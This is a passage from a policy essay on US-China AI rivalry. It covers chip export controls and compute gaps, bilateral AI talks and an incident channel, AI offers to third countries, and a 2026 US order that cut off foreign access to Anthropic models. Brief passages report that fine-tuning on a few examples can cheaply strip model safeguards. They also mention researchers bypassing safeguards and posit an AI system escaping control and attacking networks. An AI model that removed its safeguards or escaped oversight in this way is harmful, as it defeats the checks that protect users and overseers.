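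The gap in models is much smaller than the gap in compute, and estimates of it vary. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rate China's models as level with those of the rich democracies, but its chips and cloud computing as far behind. British and American government institutes found a clearer gap in cyberattacks when they tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, report that on a simulated company network that required 32 steps to take over, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models finished it in six or seven. In a test based on 41 real software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models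 did so about 20 times.

Those results cover only cyberattacks, and the testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capability. They still suggest that China's best models have not caught up with America's. They also suggest that a sixfold shortage of compute does not prevent China from competing, since Kimi K3 could do things that only closed models had been able to do not long before. Chinese laboratories can learn from published research, copy some abilities through distillation and concentrate their scarce chips on a few models. The shortage may limit how many experiments they can run and how many customers they can serve more than it limits what their best models can do.

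It is also hard to say how much of either gap the controls caused, because American companies already had far more chips and money to spend before October 2022.

Smuggling reduces the controls' effect, but nobody knows precisely by how much. CNAS, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The servers in the Supermicro case were worth $2.5 billion, slightly more than all the Hopper products Nvidia sold to China under licence in its quarter to October 2026. Testifying to Congress that autumn, Huang admitted that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China but said that the company had not known (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). In November the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplied Chinese customers with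 computing power, and six other firms in South-East Asia.

### Rhodium's two scenarios

Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies the Chinese economy, estimated what two different American policies would do to the compute gap by 2030.

In the transactional scenario, Trump lets Chinese firms rent American AI compute, but only through the big American cloud companies, and American compute peaks at 7 times Chinese compute in 2027. In the strict scenario, the government and Congress enforce the limits on remote access, crack down on smuggling and cancel the H200 licences, and the ratio rises from 6 to 12 that year. If American compute is the same in both scenarios, Chinese firms have about 40 percent less compute in 2027 in the strict scenario than in the transactional one.

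After that, the result depends heavily on how many chips China can make for itself.

| US compute as a multiple of China's in 2030 | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional policy | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

The scenarios assume that Washington can stop Chinese companies from getting around its chip controls. Rhodium thinks both policies require this, since a Chinese company will not pay an American cloud provider and accept its supervision if it can rent smuggled chips more cheaply. The assumption is hard to meet, given that Washington has had to keep patching the rules for four years.

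The table also treats American policy and Chinese production as independent, but the main objection to the controls is that they could speed up Chinese production. If strict enforcement makes Chinese production grow quickly, while continued access to American chips keeps that growth slow, the gap in 2030 is fivefold under either policy. Strict enforcement would still give the United States a wider lead in the years before 2030, which matters most if AI soon begins to improve itself. But the long-run case for the controls depends on how much they speed up China's chip industry.

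### Whether the controls caused self-reliance

China was trying to make its own chips long before 2022. The government published a national plan for the industry in 2014 and set up an investment fund of about 139 billion yuan (then worth $22 billion). Its "Made in China 2025" programme followed in 2015. Chinese leaders pursued the same goal in electric cars and solar panels, although no American embargo forced them to.

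American restrictions gave the policy more urgency. In April 2018 Washington barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company that had broken sanctions on Iran and North Korea, and ZTE nearly collapsed within weeks. Restrictions on Huawei followed in 2019. China raised a second chip fund of 204 billion yuan that year and a third fund of 344 billion yuan in 2024. The timing fits the idea that controls hastened the policy, although China's economy and ambitions were growing over the same period.

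The controls probably changed Chinese companies' behaviour more than the government's. Before 2022, Alibaba and Tencent had little reason to buy an inferior Chinese chip and rewrite their software for it. Once they could no longer rely on Nvidia, Huawei gained customers, revenue and engineers who knew how to use its products. Tao reports that programmers have already adapted DeepSeek's V4-Pro model to run on several Huawei systems. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* goes further, arguing that the controls have produced a parallel industry beyond Western influence, though it agrees that they gained time.

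That argument gives too little weight to the controls on equipment. Limits on chip sales give China a stronger motive to make its own chips, but limits on lithography machines make this harder. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, from early 2025, lists five untested assumptions of American policy, including the belief that controls would throttle Chinese chip production. Judging by production figures so far, that assumption has held up reasonably well for AI chips. China is making more of them every year but still falling further behind in total computing power.

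Relaxing the controls did not weaken China's push for self-reliance. When Washington allowed sales of the H20 again in 2025, Chinese officials told companies to avoid it, and that November the press reported that Beijing had barred foreign AI chips from data centres built with state money. Lutnick's remark about addiction gave officials a reason, but they were also protecting the market that the controls had created for Huawei. The controls therefore seem to have hastened an existing policy rather than been its main cause. Reversing them now would not undo that effect, because Beijing has already seen Washington cut off supplies several times.

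### Rare earths and the 2025 truce

China also uses export controls. It mines about 70 percent of the world's rare earths and processes about 90 percent. These metals are used in magnets, motors and weapons. In April 2025, China responded to Trump's tariffs by requiring export licences for seven of them. Car factories in the United States and Europe ran short of magnets within weeks.

The two governments spent the next six months imposing restrictions on each other. They cut tariffs at a meeting in Geneva on 12 May. The next day, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned companies that using Huawei's AI chips could violate American law. Beijing accused Washington of undermining the Geneva agreement. The United States complained that rare-earth licences were slow to arrive, and in late May it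 restricted sales of chip-design software. After talks in London, China sped up the licences and Washington lifted the software controls. Lutnick said the H20 decision in July was part of the same bargain over magnets.

In the autumn the two countries again imposed controls on each other, on a larger scale. On 29 September Washington extended its blacklist to any company at least half owned by a listed one, which affected thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. On 9 October Beijing announced that even foreign products would need a Chinese licence if rare earths from China made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. It said it would review case by case any exports for advanced chips or for AI with military uses. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. When he met Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October, each side agreed to suspend its new rule for a year. China also suspended its ban on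 selling gallium to the United States.

The truce was cooperation, since both governments changed their conduct by agreement, but it covered trade and not the dangers of AI. It is the best recent evidence that the two countries can bargain over controls, though Washington mostly obtained relief from restrictions that China had imposed in retaliation. Neither government accepted a limit on what its AI developers could build, and there is no public sign that Washington asked for one. The most valuable American controls, on Nvidia's best chips and on advanced lithography, stayed in place throughout, as one would expect if Washington wants them for their own sake.

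The truce also showed Washington that tightening controls can provoke Chinese retaliation. The United States still issued the remote-access rule on the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi for the third time in 2026, during what Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, calls a fragile truce. China's commerce ministry protested the next day that the rule interfered with normal trade. Rhodium nevertheless expects fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House to keep the United States from committing fully to either of its two scenarios. China would then keep replacing American chips as fast as it could, while American companies lost sales and Washington gained a smaller lead than strict enforcement was supposed to provide.

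## What the two governments have agreed on AI since 2023

Three days after the Commerce Department filed the remote-access rule, Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen and both spoke in favour of cooperating on AI. Since November 2023 the two governments have agreed to discuss AI risks, to warn each other about serious AI incidents, and to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. They have not agreed to limit what any developer may build.

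### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima

The United States and China both attended the first international summit on AI safety, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023. They joined 26 other countries and the European Union in declaring that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories promised to identify shared risks and cooperate on them, but accepted no rules. Further summits followed, along with an international scientific report whose advisory panel included an expert nominated by China. But China was not a member of the network of government AI safety institutes that the United States launched a year after the Bletchley summit.

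Two weeks after Bletchley, Biden and Xi agreed in California to hold government talks on AI, which took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House called the talks candid and constructive, and said the American side had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. In its account, China objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI and called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing the technology. American officials had said beforehand that their technology policies were not up for negotiation. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round under Biden.

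The most specific promise came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi, according to both governments' accounts, affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was already American policy, since the Pentagon's 2022 nuclear review had promised to keep a human "in the loop". China had not made the commitment publicly before, although nobody outside its government knows whether it had planned to do otherwise.

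The Lima statement covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. It would allow an AI system to analyse radar data and give a president a false warning of incoming missiles, as long as the president then gave the order to launch. It also has no means of verification, and inspectors would struggle to check what software a nuclear command system runs. The promise still has some value, because a government that broke it would have to deceive its own officers as well as its rival. But it requires much less restraint than a limit on frontier AI would.

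### A science agreement without AI

In 1979 the United States and China signed an agreement on science and technology, and renewed it for decades. One project from that period, a study of almost 250,000 Chinese women, showed that taking folic acid around the time of pregnancy prevents serious birth defects of the spine and brain. Both countries and many others used the result.

By 2023 many members of Congress wanted to end the US-China Science and Technology Agreement because they thought China had used it to gain military technology. The Biden administration extended it twice for six months, then let it lapse in August 2024 while the two sides negotiated. On 13 December 2024 they renewed it for five years, but only for basic research between government agencies. The American side said the new version excluded critical and emerging technologies, including AI and semiconductors. It also added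 protections for researchers' safety and rules on sharing data.

The two governments kept a form of benefit-sharing by removing the technologies they were competing over from the agreement. This was probably necessary to save the agreement, but it makes the renewal poor evidence that they could share AI.

### Three summits in 2026

Trump's return to office in January 2025 interrupted official contact on AI. At a summit in Paris that February, China signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, and the United States refused to. When Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce in October, Xi listed AI among the areas where their countries could cooperate, but the two leaders announced no AI talks.

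During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Before the visit, Washington had imposed sanctions on Chinese companies, and a White House memo had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Specialists disagreed about how much the summit had achieved. Fudan University thought it had helped to put AI into a more pragmatic framework, while contributors to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure that the new channels would produce results.

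The first session took place in September, the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. The two countries' chief trade negotiators, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, led it. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the session was part of the eighth round of US-China trade consultations.

After the visit, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for AI incidents. Their texts match closely, with two small differences. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says the next exchange will be "in November", while the White House said "by" November. The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text calls it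 AI throughout. The Chinese text also says that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, but they published a few hours before the White House released its account. Their description is still fair in one sense, because neither government has published an agreement on how the channel will work.

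The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November added little that anyone can confirm. According to the Chinese account in People's Daily's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI security risks and for keeping AI under human control, while Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The account contains no new commitment on AI. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), published by the news aggregator BigGo Finance, reports that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" but gives no details of what they would require. That report is hard to square with Trump's other remarks. He had been reluctant to add guardrails after the September summit, and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*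 (2026) reports that in Shenzhen he opposed global AI rules. China, by contrast, has proposed a world organisation for AI. A bilateral understanding would be compatible with Trump's position, but there is no published text to judge.

It is also unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place as a separate session. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may count the summit itself as that session. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and the trade truce runs until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

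### What the incident channel would have to do

The incident channel is the most practical AI agreement between the two governments, but most of its design is unknown. Washington originally proposed an alert system for incidents that count as national security threats, but the White House announcement does not define an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

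A government has a reason to use such a channel when its rival could otherwise misread an accident. Suppose an American AI system escapes control and breaks into Chinese networks. If there is a 30 percent chance that Beijing takes this for a deliberate attack, and that mistake would do the United States 50 units of harm, a warning that cuts the chance to 10 percent prevents 10 units of expected harm. Washington should send the warning unless admitting the accident would do it more harm than that. But if the system misbehaves only inside an American laboratory, Beijing has nothing to misread, so a warning would prevent no harm and would still reveal a weakness. The two governments are therefore more likely to use the channel to report accidents that cross borders than near misses, although developers in both countries could learn a lot from near misses.

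In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) notes that some people compare the channel to the Cold War hotline. Washington and Moscow set up that hotline in 1963 and used it in a crisis in 1967, when war in the Middle East brought their fleets close together. China has been less willing to use crisis lines. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart and Beijing declined. Beijing has tended to treat such calls as a reward for the other side's good behaviour. If it treats AI alerts the same way, the channel could fail when the two governments most need it.

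### The agreements beside the controls

The table sets each occasion beside what Washington did to its technology controls in the six months before.

| Occasion | What the two sides promised | What has followed | US controls in the preceding six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | To cooperate on frontier AI risks | More summits and a scientific report | Tightened in October 2023 |
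| Geneva, May 2024 | To exchange views on AI risks | No second round under Biden | Tightened slightly in May 2024, when Washington revoked some licences to supply Huawei |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control of nuclear use | No public means of checking | Tightened in September 2024, on chipmaking and quantum technology |
| Science agreement, December 2024 | Five more years of basic research, without AI | In force | Tightened in December 2024 |
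| Beijing, May 2026 | To start AI safety talks | First session in September | Eased in January 2026 |
| Washington, September 2026 | Regular AI dialogue and an incident channel | No public sign that the channel is working | Mixed: licences for H200 sales, but stricter guidance on Chinese subsidiaries abroad |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Closer communication, with no confirmed new commitment | Too early to tell | Tightened three days before |

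Five of the seven occasions followed a tightening of controls, so new controls have not stopped the two governments from talking. For example, Washington tightened its chip controls on 2 December 2024, China banned gallium sales to the United States the next day, and the two governments signed the renewal of their science agreement ten days later.

Washington added restrictions so often that almost any meeting held between October 2023 and March 2026 would have come within six months after a new one, whatever prompted the meeting. The count is therefore weak evidence that pressure works, though supporters of restriction might cite it.

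The regular dialogue and the incident channel came in 2026, after Washington had allowed H200 sales, a sequence that supporters of sharing can cite. But the sales and the talks probably both happened because China's control of rare earths had forced a truce that both leaders wanted to last. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) judges that Beijing wanted to head off new tariffs and export controls and buy time. The diplomatic calendar also contributed, since Trump issued the invitation for September during his visit in May, and he would have had reason to attend a regional summit in Shenzhen anyway. AI had also become far more capable since 2023, so both governments had more to worry about.

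The table also leaves out periods when the governments agreed on nothing, which a fair test would need to include. In 2025 Washington tightened controls in January and April and eased them in May and July, but no AI talks followed either the tightening or the easing. The change of president explains the lack of talks at least as well as the chip rules do. Biden's officials had wanted to discuss AI safety with China while tightening controls, whereas Trump's began by rejecting much of the safety agenda and later took up the talks.

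The promises also differ too much to count equally. Lima and Shenzhen each produced one agreement, but one contains a specific rule and the other a general wish. The record covers only seven cases and two American presidents, and there are at least four other plausible causes, so it can't show whether sharing or restriction makes agreement more likely. Neither policy has yet produced a verified limit on AI.

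The defence bill before Congress could provide a somewhat better test. If lawmakers ban sales of advanced chips against the wishes of the officials who run the talks, the change in controls will depend less on how diplomacy is going, and observers could see whether Beijing continues the talks.

### Whether anyone has tied AI talks to chips

Neither government has publicly made AI safety talks conditional on chip policy. China came closest in Geneva, where it protested against the chip controls but did not walk out. The United States has traded decisions on chips for things such as rare-earth magnets and a share of Nvidia's revenue, but it has not publicly asked for a safety measure in return.

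The two governments do link AI to trade in the way they run the talks. Bessent and He bargain over tariffs and rare earths, and China's commerce ministry says that follow-up on AI will continue under the same trade mechanism. Bessent's department also directed the work on the remote-access rule, which came out six days after he described the plan for exchanging warnings. China's protest against the rule did not prevent the Shenzhen summit, but CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who expect the new chip curbs to test the détente. If the truce lapses in January, the two governments could stop scheduling AI talks for reasons unrelated to AI.

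### Keeping the talks separate, or using chips to get more

Brookings recommends keeping safety talks separate from export controls. One reason to do so is that a warning about a runaway model helps both countries, so neither should need a concession in return for sharing it. The former American officials in Chow's report add that the talks give Washington insight into China's advances and weak spots. If they are right, Washington would hurt itself by withholding talks as a punishment.

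Separation also protects the talks from other disputes. In November 2023 American and Chinese officials held their first talks on nuclear arms control in nearly five years. Beijing suspended the talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. The Lima statement four months later shows that such a break need not last, but it came from the two leaders and did not restart the expert talks. A dispute over chips could interrupt technical work on AI in the same way, and new chip rules are more frequent than large arms sales.

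The argument for linking AI talks to chip access is that separate talks achieve little because they require few concessions. Beijing has given up nothing valuable in AI agreements so far, and advanced chips are among the few things for which it might make a real concession. The Soviet Union admitted Western specialists to its computer rooms because it wanted the computers. Salib's proposal to threaten trade unless China accepts a mutual slowdown rests on similar reasoning. Inspectors would also probably have to count chips to verify a limit on frontier training, so negotiations over such a limit could hardly exclude chips.

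Both arguments can be right, because they concern agreements of different sizes. Suppose Washington values an exchange of warnings at 2 and a verified limit on training at 15, after allowing for the chips it would give up, and sees a 10 percent chance of getting the limit. If it puts both in one package, the expected value is 1.7 (0.1 × 17). If it secures the warnings first and negotiates the limit separately, the expected value is 3.5 (2 + 0.1 × 15). The single package is better only if withholding the warnings raises the chance of the larger deal above about 21 percent. That seems unlikely, since Beijing would hardly limit its frontier AI just to get an exchange of warnings.

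Washington has good reason to keep the incident channel and the exchange of testing methods out of the chip dispute, and to offer chips only in exchange for a limit that China would otherwise refuse. Such an offer would need officials with authority over export controls, so Bessent and He are better placed to make it than the diplomats who met in Geneva. Bessent and He could still hand the incident channel to technical staff who would keep answering it during a trade dispute.

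## AI offered to third countries and their populations

Washington and Beijing share little AI with each other, but they compete to supply it to other countries. American companies, with their government's help, sell complete AI systems and the chips to run them. Chinese companies publish models that anyone can download. These offers could help the two governments cooperate if they led to joint projects or common rules for suppliers. The offers could also split the world into two camps, one dependent on American AI and the other on Chinese AI.

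### American packages and data centres

In July 2025 an executive order directed the Commerce Department to promote exports of "full-stack" AI packages, which combine hardware, data, models, security and applications. Groups of companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). One aim listed in the agency's call for proposals is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries, so rivalry with China was part of the programme from the start.

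On 16 November 2026 the department picked the first 33 groups. American diplomats will offer the groups' AI packages to foreign governments from a menu (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). Chosen packages get faster export-control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. Selection does not guarantee a sale. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) also warn in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the government may approve deals that companies would have made anyway. Such deals would be ordinary trade rather than benefit-sharing. Also on 16 November, the department filed the remote-access rule, which made advanced chips harder to send to Indonesia, Malaysia and three other countries.

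The data-centre deals involve much more hardware. In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents attended the unveiling of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the US Department of Commerce called the largest of its kind outside the United States (*UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). By December 2026 builders had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, or 4 percent of the planned capacity, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. At roughly two kilowatts per chip, including supporting equipment, 200 megawatts could power about 100,000 leading AI chips once the buildings are in service. Since the announcement, Iran has named the site as a target, and the UAE has decided to replace the single campus with smaller, hardened sites (Stan, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, 2026).

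On 23 November Washington agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. Under the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), up to 100,000 would go to Qatar's national AI company and up to 200,000 to data centres that American companies run in Qatar. The buyers must control physical and remote access and check who their customers are.

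Qatar and the UAE are among the world's richest countries, so these deals do little for the people with least access to AI. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 count in which only 39 countries had public cloud data centres. Just 30 of those countries had data centres with graphics processors, the chips that run most AI.

### Chinese models, training and a new organisation

China's most widely used offer is the AI models whose weights Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies publish. Akimitsu's figures from OpenRouter suggest that developers in many countries use these models. Usage is better evidence than any government's announcement that AI is reaching other countries, but the figures don't show how many of the users live in poor ones.

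The Chinese government offers developing countries training and a voice in AI governance. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping these countries build AI skills and infrastructure. Two months later the government promised to hold ten training programmes for them by the end of 2025. Training courses are cheap, but they help little if the participants' home countries lack computers that can run a good model.

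On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes broad aims, such as making AI beneficial, safe and fair, but no budget or programmes. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that, at the opening of a conference the next day, Xi presented the organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that every country needed a seat at the table. The new members have so far gained a forum, and it is too early to say whether they will also gain compute or money.

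| Offer | Announced | Delivered by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American export programme | Government support for 33 groups of companies | The companies' place on the menu |
| UAE–US campus | 5 gigawatts | Buildings for 0.2 gigawatts, not yet in service |
| Qatar deal | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 | Permission in principle |
| Chinese open-weight models | Free weights | Weights already in wide use |
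| Chinese training | Ten programmes by the end of 2025 | Workshops since September 2024 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Cooperation on AI development and governance | A founding agreement with 29 signatories |

### Eighteen days without Fable

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could cut off foreign users' access to American AI. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement applied to foreigners in every country, including the United States, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

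An American company had warned officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Without those safeguards, someone could use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and said other companies' models shared them, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes. The government did not publish the letter.

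Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. A group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure regained access to it, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic said Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions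 on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick said the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary, argues that the order was hard to sustain because foreigners could get similar capabilities elsewhere. That may have added to the pressure, but Anthropic's concessions are at least as good an explanation, since Lutnick gave them as the reason in his letter.

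The order also relied on an unusually broad reading of the law. Mayer Brown says the department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology, and that under official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, using software remotely was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued. If the courts reject the government's reading, Washington may need a new law before it can issue a similar order, which would make foreigners' access to American models somewhat more secure.

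One of the order's legal grounds was the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. But Anthropic already refused to serve China, so the shutdown probably harmed American allies more than China.

### What other governments learned

The first reactions came from Europe. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) used the phrase "wake-up call" in its headline, and its *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reported the European Commission's warning that the controls should not discriminate. Canadian leaders were also alarmed, and Martindale's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (2026) describes a fear that arbitrary American rules could cut off foreign projects. Four months later, Reiners' *Washington Could Defuse Europe's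 "Kill Switch" Fears* (2026) still described the shutdown as increasing Europe's desire for AI sovereignty, meaning control over the AI a country relies on.

India is also hedging against heavy reliance on American technology, according to Just Security. The article attributes this to a general American shift away from rules-based export policy, not only to the June order.

These are mostly statements, and a ministry that worries about a kill switch may still buy the best model available. Suppose an American model is worth 10 a year to a government and a Chinese open-weight model is worth 7. Suppose also that the government would lose 20 while rebuilding its systems if Washington cut off access to the American model. The government should prefer the American model as long as it thinks the chance of a cutoff that year is below 15 percent.

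It could also pay 1 a year to keep the Chinese model ready as a backup, which would reduce the loss from a cutoff to 5. The backup is worth paying for if the chance of a cutoff is above about 7 percent, but above 40 percent it is better to rely on the Chinese model alone. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a short shutdown could lead many governments to arrange a backup and few to abandon the American model. Washington would then keep most of its customers but lose much of its leverage, because a threat to cut off access is weaker against a country that has a backup.

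Building a leading model at home is not realistic for most countries. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of training at the frontier grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. At that pace, a country that could just afford it today would need between 8 and 43 times as much money in three years. They recommend cheaper forms of protection:

- negotiating guarantees of access
- running models on computers at home
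- keeping open-weight models in reserve
- pooling resources with neighbours
- training specialists and improving basic cybersecurity.

An access guarantee would need to hold during a security scare. Washington could promise, for instance, to give hospitals and power companies in allied countries 90 days' notice before cutting off their access. But other governments know that U.S. officials would not want to wait that long if they believed a model was helping attackers break into networks.

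The June order also makes an American offer to China less believable. Washington cut off its own allies' access to a model over a security concern about one company's safeguards. Chinese officials considering a deal based on access to American models would have to expect worse treatment than Canada got.

### Models that nobody can recall

If a hospital in Laos downloads an open-weight model, neither the United States nor China can later switch it off, and the hospital can adapt it to local languages without sending patients' records abroad. Gomes considers open weights one of the main ways for poorer countries to gain AI capacity, because somebody else has already paid for the training.

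Running an AI model takes hardware even when its weights are free. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, so it takes about ten of Nvidia's H200 chips just to hold the model in memory. At $30,000 per chip, that is $300,000, not counting servers, electricity and staff. Poor countries can afford older levels of AI performance much more easily than the latest, because smaller models run on ordinary computers and the price of a given level of performance has fallen fast. Gomes cites a 280-fold drop between November 2022 and October 2024 in the cost of using a system as good as GPT-3.5.

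The developer of an open-weight model usually cannot see when someone misuses it, let alone stop them. Gomes reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found that training on a few dozen examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. When British and American testers assessed Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

Gomes replies that restriction doesn't remove the danger, because people who can't get a supervised model turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers or unsupervised copies. The safeguards on closed models can also be weakened. In one experiment, researchers did this to an OpenAI model with ten training examples for under 20 cents, using the company's own service for customising models.

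That comparison is only partly right. A company that finds such an attack on its own service can close the account and fix the flaw, as Anthropic agreed to do in June, but a developer can't recall a model it has published. The displacement argument is also weaker for the most capable models, since users can only move to an unsupervised alternative if one exists. If no developer publishes a model that can design a pathogen, restricting access to closed models with that ability does keep it scarce. Open release is therefore a good way to share translation, teaching or routine medical tools, but not the most dangerous abilities.

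A country that uses China's open-weight models still depends partly on Beijing. It can keep the models it has, but it needs new releases to stay up to date, and China may tighten control over exports of its best models. A country that counted on free Chinese models indefinitely could then fall several generations behind, though it would not lose its existing services overnight the way Anthropic's customers did.

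### When conditions become coercion

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, doubt that sharing will make poorer countries more independent. They compare it to foreign aid, with the United States and China using gifts to compete for influence, and note that similar promises have fallen short before. Under international health agreements, for example, developing countries were supposed to receive benefits in return for access to their genetic resources, but they have usually had little share in the resulting vaccines and other products.

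Dennis and colleagues list coercion among the main problems with benefit-sharing. A powerful country could use access to AI to push a weaker one into policies against its own interests. The risk grows over time, because losing access would do more harm to a ministry that has rebuilt its tax system around a foreign model than to one still testing it.

One argument for attaching conditions to AI access is that some conditions make everyone safer. Dennis and colleagues suggest tying access to compliance with safety protocols. For example, a country might receive a powerful biology model on condition that it screens users and keeps the model away from terrorists. India's 1974 nuclear test showed suppliers in the Atoms for Peace era what can happen when they don't insist on inspections.

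Whether a condition is coercive depends mostly on what it requires. A rule about how the recipient uses the shared technology has a clear safety purpose, particularly if every recipient faces the same rule and knows it in advance, while a demand to vote with the supplier at the United Nations has none. The Qatar deal falls between these. Checking customers and guarding buildings prevents theft and misuse, but it also helps Washington keep chips from China, a goal Qatar might not have chosen itself.

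The June order did badly by this standard. It responded to a real danger, but foreign customers did not know the rule in advance. They could do nothing to satisfy it because the fault lay in the model's safeguards, and only Anthropic could negotiate a way out of the order.

Competition between suppliers limits coercion, because a country that dislikes American terms can turn to China. It also limits useful conditions, such as those for safety, because a Chinese laboratory could publish an equally good biology model without them. As with nuclear exports, safety conditions would be much harder to avoid if both powers required them. Offers to third countries give the United States and China few other practical reasons to cooperate.

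Larger recipient countries can also bargain. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India, OpenAI's second-largest market when they wrote, could demand better terms for itself and other developing countries. A small country with few customers has much less bargaining power unless it joins a larger group.

### Whether gifts change opinion and policy

The best evidence that sharing benefits can win goodwill comes from health aid. In *Doing Well by Doing Good* (2014), Goldsmith, Horiuchi and Wood studied PEPFAR, the programme through which the United States has paid for HIV treatment abroad since 2003. The United States may give more aid to countries where it is already popular, so simply comparing aid with opinion would be misleading. The researchers therefore used the severity of each country's HIV epidemic to predict how much aid it received, then compared the predicted aid with opinion surveys.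 They found that the programme substantially improved opinions of the United States.

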